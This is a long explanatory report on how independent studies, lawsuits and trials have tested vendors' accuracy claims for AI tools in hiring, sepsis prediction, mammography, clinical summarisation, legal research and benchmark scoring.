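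Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid test, and their results contradict the assumption that a CV and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable. Stable results wouldn't have shown that the products were valid, since software that gave everyone the same score would be perfectly stable. The researchers also mention an automated phone interview, tried by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, that gave "English competency" scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

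These tests date from 2022 or earlier, and both vendors may have changed their models since. It is also unclear how many employers relied on the scores. Crystal said 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but didn't separate hiring from other uses such as sales.

### What the Workday lawsuit has disclosed

Academics can test a product that accepts uploads, and vendors sometimes volunteer their data. A lawsuit can also compel a vendor to hand over records. The most important such case in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, filed in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies using Workday's software. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. In June 2026, the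 judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

The case does not appear to have made any measured selection or error rates public so far. The latest details come from Workday's two November 2026 filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday wants to stop applicants from suing as a group, including more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the three disputed features came from two companies, each customer decides whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

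The applicants would struggle to supply that evidence, because a rejected candidate rarely knows which features an employer had switched on. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is very weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have nearly all been rejected, and their accounts would look alike whether or not the software changed anyone's chances. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, with the features on and off.

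The data Workday handed over contains no ages. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. Unless someone can link applicants' ages to those records, no one can use the data to test whether the software disadvantages older people or treats them fairly.

Workday also argues that applicants should not be allowed to sue together because the court would have to judge its role one job at a time. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact job by job too. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the race and sex claims go ahead as a class action, experts for both sides will have a strong reason to calculate selection rates for each job, though the court may keep some of the results confidential.

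## Epic's sepsis alarm and other hospital AI

Hospital AI is easier to audit than hiring software. The experts in the Workday lawsuit did not have applicants' ages, and hiring records rarely show whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. A hospital that runs a disease alarm can store every score the software gives, and it later records which patients had the disease, so its own researchers can compare the two. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers did this for Epic Systems' widely used sepsis alarm and found that it performed much worse than the company had reported.

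### Sepsis and the alarm Epic sold

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat resemble those of other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

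Epic makes electronic health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It built the Epic Sepsis Model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each item of data and turns the total into a risk score from 0 to 100.

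Aquino (2019) describes how the alarm worked at Saint Louis University Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software calculated a score from each patient's vital signs, blood results, existing illnesses, drugs, and tubes or drips. If the score reached 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward, the clinician saw a pop-up warning that the patient might develop sepsis. The clinician then had to open a list of sepsis tests and treatments or explain why the patient didn't need them.

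The model came with Epic's record software, so hospitals that already had the software could adopt it easily. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms.

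Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company also said the model could identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians did.

### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

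A stay counted as a sepsis case if it met either the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a second definition. The second required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other. By these definitions, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The researchers used only scores from before sepsis began.

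The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at a threshold of 6, which the hospital had adopted: sensitivity of 33%, specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The underlying counts work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
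| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 18% of stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,971 ÷ 843). The lack of an alarm was not very reassuring either, since 5% of unflagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would need to do 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours. For a system that alerts only once per patient, it reported 15 patients per case, whereas Singh reported eight. The counts in the table support Singh's figure.

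Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The alarm therefore flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

The model caught 183 of the roughly 860 sepsis patients who did not get prompt antibiotics, or 21%. The 860 includes those 183 patients and about 680 of the 1,709 whom the model missed, since about 40% of the missed patients also went without prompt antibiotics. Several news reports wrote that the model caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. That figure is too low because it divides the 183 by all sepsis patients, including those whom clinicians treated promptly.

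### Epic's reply on thresholds and definitions

Epic said that the threshold of 6 was low and suited "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net", and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one and see fewer false alarms. It also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that customers could see the full formula. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's argument that the model would likely have identified "183 patients who otherwise might have been missed".

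The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold would also increase the number of missed sepsis cases, and the supposedly low one Michigan used had already missed 67% of them. Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Another study tried thresholds of 8 to 10, according to EHRIntelligence. There were fewer false alarms, but the model missed more cases. Clinicians had also typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. The weights in this version were fixed, so a hospital could choose when the alarm went off and who saw it, but couldn't adapt the formula to its own patients.

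Epic has a stronger case on false alarms. According to Aquino, the company had told customers to expect a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, so a careful buyer could have worked out that most alarms at a low threshold would be false.

The most important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic trained the model to predict cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. But Singh also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently.

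An earlier study helps test how much the definition of sepsis matters. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) used billing codes to identify sepsis at five Colorado hospitals. One of its authors worked for Epic. The study measured an AUC of 0.73, much closer to Epic's range but still below it. At a threshold of 5, the positive predictive value was 44%.

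The 44% positive predictive value looks high partly because 18% of stays were counted as sepsis. At Michigan's rate of 7%, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a value of about 20%. The score also reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

Tests at other hospitals have produced AUCs as high as 0.83, so Epic's advertised range was achievable in some places, but hospitals couldn't count on it.

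An Epic spokesperson also told Becker's that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health, a South Carolina hospital group, and by 7% at Yale after they adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation gives the Prisma reduction as 4%, possibly because one figure is relative and the other is in percentage points. A model with a mediocre AUC could still improve survival, which is what patients care about most. But hospitals that install an alarm often improve the rest of their sepsis care at the same time, so a fall in deaths is weak evidence that the alarm caused it.

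### Doctors' suspicions in the patient record

The Colorado lactate result raised the possibility that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors were already doing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of the later scores.

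| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. Before any of these orders, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance would. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis (4.9%), so an alarm at this stage gave clinicians no useful information.

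Researchers call this problem label leakage, which means that the data fed to a model contains hints of the answer. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already thought. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had taken one of these steps before the patient met the formal criteria. Even the middle row of the table therefore includes many scores that came too late to help.

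Some of the drop may instead come from the model having less data early in a stay. This study and the 2021 one come from the same hospital and overlapping years, so they aren't independent evidence about hospitals in general. For the patients Kamran and colleagues studied, though, the results contradict Epic's claim that the model spots hard-to-recognise cases before clinicians do.

Results from elsewhere varied. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two county emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alarms, or about one in 13,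 were right. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the company began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula.

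Wong, first author on the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. That test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had just started using the new version. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92.

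To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the cases in the analysis. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
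| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged patients per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. This was a reasonable way to test the model as Epic intends it to work. But the alarm could not have warned anyone about those patients. With them included, it caught only 42% to 54% of cases.

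Epic's AUC claim for the new version is confirmed. The AUC at three sites matched or beat the bottom of Epic's claimed range, and Michigan's fell just short. The research team included some of the company's best-known critics. The model kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. It typically raised the alarm 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed suspicion.

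Comparing the old model's 0.63 with the new model's scores of up to 0.92 exaggerates the improvement, because the new study included people who only visited the emergency department, many of whom were probably easy to rule out. On the same patients, the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, with a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14%. The new model beat it at every site.

False alarms are still a problem. Staff who respond to every high score must deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, researchers at Tufts found an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each patient once, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The second method is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis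 Definitions*, from April 2026, also reports many false positives, and its results changed substantially with the definition of sepsis.

The four-site study doesn't show whether the new model saves lives or how it performs without local training. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Why hospitals can test these claims

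Researchers didn't need a vendor's permission to collect the data for any of these tests. Michigan's software had already scored the patients in the 2024 study, so the researchers "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The diagnoses were in the same records. Hospitals also employ people who can analyse such data and have professional reasons to publish the results.

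Hospital researchers can't disclose proprietary information and may worry about damaging their employer's relationship with Epic, according to Gulf News Blog's *Health record company pays hospitals* (2021), which repeats STAT's reporting. Hospitals also don't always check the alarm's performance. Saint Louis was only starting to collect its own results in 2019, and the Michigan study appeared about four years after the model's launch.

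Records show who developed sepsis, but not what would have happened to the same patients without the alarm. A randomised trial can test the software's effect because chance alone decides which patients it is used on.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Swedish researchers ran such a trial, called MASAI, for software that helps radiologists read mammograms. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

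The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Lund University led the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) lists the Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and government research funds as funders, but not ScreenPoint.

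In earlier results, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less screen-reading work. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some grow too slowly to cause harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Interval cancers include those that screening missed, and tend to be more dangerous.

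HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than double reading by more than a margin they had set in advance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI. The trial's other figures imply that it was about 80%, compared with 73.8% for double reading.

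ScreenPoint instead emphasised a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* repeats the company's claim that its software contributed to this reduction, and The Lancet's own publicity also used the figure. The rate of 1.55 is 12% below 1.76, but those rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers. With numbers this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ScreenPoint's figure of 27% fewer aggressive cancers is based on even fewer cases.

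The MASAI trial confirms that this software can take over much of the second radiologist's work without making screening worse. The claim that it prevents interval cancers is promising but unproven. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. It tested one product in one country, so other vendors can't claim its result for their own products.

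### Pieces Technologies' advertised error rate

Generative AI is harder to check against hospital records. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for clinicians. It advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the AI has made up. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces' products.

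In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office had called the company's advertised rates "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have broken the state's consumer protection law. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

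The company signed a five-year "assurance of voluntary compliance." It must explain clearly in its advertising what its accuracy figures mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have a third-party auditor substantiate them.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by the error rate it claimed. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the allegations, and neither side appears to have published a measured error rate that would settle the dispute. Paxton's case is therefore weaker evidence than the FTC's case against Workado, in which the agency could cite test results.

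A rate this low would be difficult to confirm. Assuming the rate is per summary, testers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors. Disproving the claim could require checking far fewer summaries, since a handful of severe errors in a random sample of a few thousand would be enough.

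The hospitals have the summaries and the patient records behind them, but nobody routinely logs errors in the summaries the way they log sepsis diagnoses. A clinician would have to compare each summary with the patient's chart and decide whether any error was severe, using an agreed definition of "severe". Until a hospital or an auditor does this and publishes the results, outsiders can't test the claim.

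## Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

Anyone can look up a court case that an AI tool cites, whereas few people outside a hospital can compare an AI summary with the patient's chart. Judges and opposing lawyers often check these citations, and they have found many to cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database that now lists over 2,000 rulings, from many countries, about material that AI tools invented. That count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such a mistake.

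LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell AI tools that they advertised as a solution to invented citations. In the best independent test, Stanford University researchers found that the tools still made many errors, mostly by misdescribing real cases.

### How the tools look up the law

A chatbot working alone answers a legal question from whatever its model retained from training. For an obscure case, it may produce a realistic name and date that are wrong. The legal tools add a search step, in a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):

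1. The software searches the vendor's database for documents that resemble the question.
2. It gives the language model text from those documents along with the question.
3. The model writes an answer based on that text, with citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Stanford test, compares this to an open-book exam. A model given real cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still go wrong in at least three ways.

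The search may fetch the wrong documents. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which sounds similar but is unrelated. The search may also fetch a case from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a later court has overruled. Even when the search finds the right document, the model may misread it. Thomson Reuters' tool credited a court with recognising players' rights to their creations in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing the defendant's announcement.

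### What the vendors advertised

LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" when it launched Lexis+ AI, and later strengthened the claim to "100% hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters said that AI-Assisted Research, the tool in its Westlaw database, had built-in checks "that ensure our answers are grounded in good law".

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in a 2024 podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) gives the context, which narrows the claim. Dahn went on to say that the company didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". The tool's homepage also warned users that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies".

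### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. There were four kinds:

- 80 general research questions, including some from practice bar exams
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the court or on recent changes in the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
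- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had no access to legal documents in this test. They graded every answer by hand. When another grader independently marked a sample of 48 answers, the grades matched 85% of the time.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond, gave irrelevant information or left out citations for its main points. Only answers that were correct and properly sourced counted as accurate. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

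| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI also answered more questions accurately than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool answered fewer accurately, and it hallucinated less largely because it left more questions without a complete answer. Its complete answers were hardly more reliable than GPT-4's. At least for the 2024 versions, these results confirm the claim that Lexis+ AI improves on a general chatbot, but they support only a narrower claim for Westlaw's tool, that it hallucinates on fewer questions.

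The comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have raised its error rate by making it less likely to decline to answer. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

The two companies' tools tended to fail for different reasons. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misinterpreted them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations.

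### Real cases cited for things they don't say

LexisNexis replied that the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that a "linked" citation is one users can click on and read. If the tool couldn't match a citation to the company's database, it showed the citation without a link.

By that standard, almost none of the errors in the study would count. Magesh and colleagues describe in detail 16 hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, none of which involves an invented case. In one, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The rest misstate the law or misdescribe real authorities, and several state the opposite of what the court decided. The 16 are illustrations, not a random sample, and the article doesn't give separate totals for false statements and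 unsupported citations. Readers therefore can't recalculate the 17% and 33% under the narrower definition, though both would probably fall a long way.

The researchers argue that the narrow definition leads to absurd results. Under it, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would be "hallucination-free". In a less extreme example, they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited a real Virginia case, but a different judge had written the opinion.

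*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) also argues for a broad definition, under which a citation has to support the specific claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. Misdescribed cases may be more dangerous than invented ones, because a lawyer can find out with one search that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it says something else.

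LexisNexis's claim holds only if "hallucination-free" means that the linked document exists. The company later put it more carefully: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Some of Westlaw's answers relied on cases that courts had overruled or reversed, which contradicts Thomson Reuters' assurance about "good law". The tool often didn't cite those cases, possibly because its software suppressed citations to bad law after the model had already used them. Dahn's "nearly zero" may well be true of made-up cases, but it is false of hallucinations in the study's broader sense.

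### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's tool. The researchers had asked Thomson Reuters for access three times, and the company had refused. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guides, templates and articles for lawyers.

Thomson Reuters objected that the study had tested the wrong product. Emily Colbert, a senior vice president, wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its own material, including many in the study. That is a fair explanation for the 63% of the tool's answers that were incomplete, but not for its false ones. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge manager, showed that the choice of product could matter. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice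 Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling. When Lambert put the same question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the mistake.

Colbert wrote that Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool in the days before publication, but the researchers say they got access after the study's first release. They tested the tool in late May. Colbert had been "confident the results will be positive", but the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product that Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable.

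In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the first version of the study to advertise that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. The proper comparison was with Westlaw's tool, and Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at about one and a half times that tool's rate.

Dahn responded to the updated Stanford study on behalf of Thomson Reuters. The company's own tests had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate. Those tests used hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that Stanford found a higher error rate partly because its study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

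The study's results give this explanation little support. The false-premise and factual questions are probably the least typical of a lawyer's work. Without them, Westlaw's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37% (56 of 150). On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, such as the four factors in fair use, Westlaw's tool hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, but a tool that was right 90% of the time would almost never do that badly.

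The study's questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. Thomson Reuters could be right that about 90% of answers to its customers' questions are accurate, which would still leave about one in ten inaccurate. But it doesn't appear to have published those questions or the grades, so outsiders can't test the figure.

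### The Vals AI reports and the vendors that stayed out

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. It tests a product only with the vendor's approval and allows the vendor to withdraw before publication.

| Report | What it tested | Products with published results | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters), Vincent AI (vLex), Harvey, Oliver (Vecflow) | Lexis+ AI withdrew |
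| October 2025 | Legal research | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't join; vLex withdrew |

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Vals had evaluated Lexis+ AI before LexisNexis withdrew. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters explained its absence from the October report. Vendors with poor results have an obvious reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform, though a withdrawal doesn't prove that a product did badly.

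Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR* (2025), used 200 questions written with large law firms. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

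Vals discloses that at least one participant is its customer. It told the products which jurisdiction to search, which made the task easier. The lawyers' shorter answers may have lost marks for leaving out points in the model answers, so their lower score doesn't necessarily mean they made more mistakes.

The three legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored an average of six points higher on citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT could search the web, unlike the GPT-4 model in the Stanford test, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. By 2025, a legal vendor claiming to be more accurate than a general chatbot needed to compare its product with one that could search the web. This comparison has no published results for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

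Vals AI's more recent legal evaluation doesn't fill that gap. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), it covered 23 AI models' answers to people with civil legal problems, not the vendors' research tools.

### Whether the old error rates still apply

The Stanford article appeared in 2025, but its rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April that year, just as the researchers finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution for this reason. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still quotes the range of 17% to 33%. Nobody appears to have published a newer overall rate for the current LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products.

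The language models behind such tools have improved since 2024, but they may not produce fewer bad citations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a fairly consistent improvement with each generation of models, but *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study that found no consistent decline in hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. In that study, GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

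In 2026, Westlaw's AI still cited real laws that didn't support its claims. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested it on surveys of state laws, including whether each state lets employers make voluntary contributions to reduce their rates. The paper describes 16 cases in which the tool wrongly reported that a state had such a provision. For Alabama and Florida, it cited rules about how to appeal a rate. Its answer for Virginia stated that the statutes it had found didn't mention a deadline, but gave one anyway on the basis of "general practice".

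*Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

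## AI developers' benchmark scores, re-run by outsiders

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters could decline to take part in Vals AI's published tests. Developers of general-purpose AI models have less control, because they advertise scores on shared tests, called benchmarks, that outsiders can often run. On simple question-and-answer tests, outsiders have mostly got scores close to the developers' own. The biggest disputes have been over scores that developers got using an unreleased version of a model or special software around it.

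### What moves a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly, while skilled non-experts answer only 34% correctly, even with web access.

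Two testers can use the same questions and still get different scores, because they have to make several other choices:

- **The prompt.** Testers word their instructions differently and may insist on an exact answer format. Epoch AI measured 15% on GPQA Diamond for a model called Yi-34B-Chat, which is worse than guessing, because the model often didn't format its answers as required.
- **The number of attempts.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one software test on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.
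- **The computing budget.** ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.
- **The tools.** A model working on a long task needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools and manages its memory. On a coding benchmark, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.
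- **The model version.** A developer may test a version that it never releases. Companies that host the same open model can also introduce errors, such as cutting off long answers.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outsiders reported about 17% of them.

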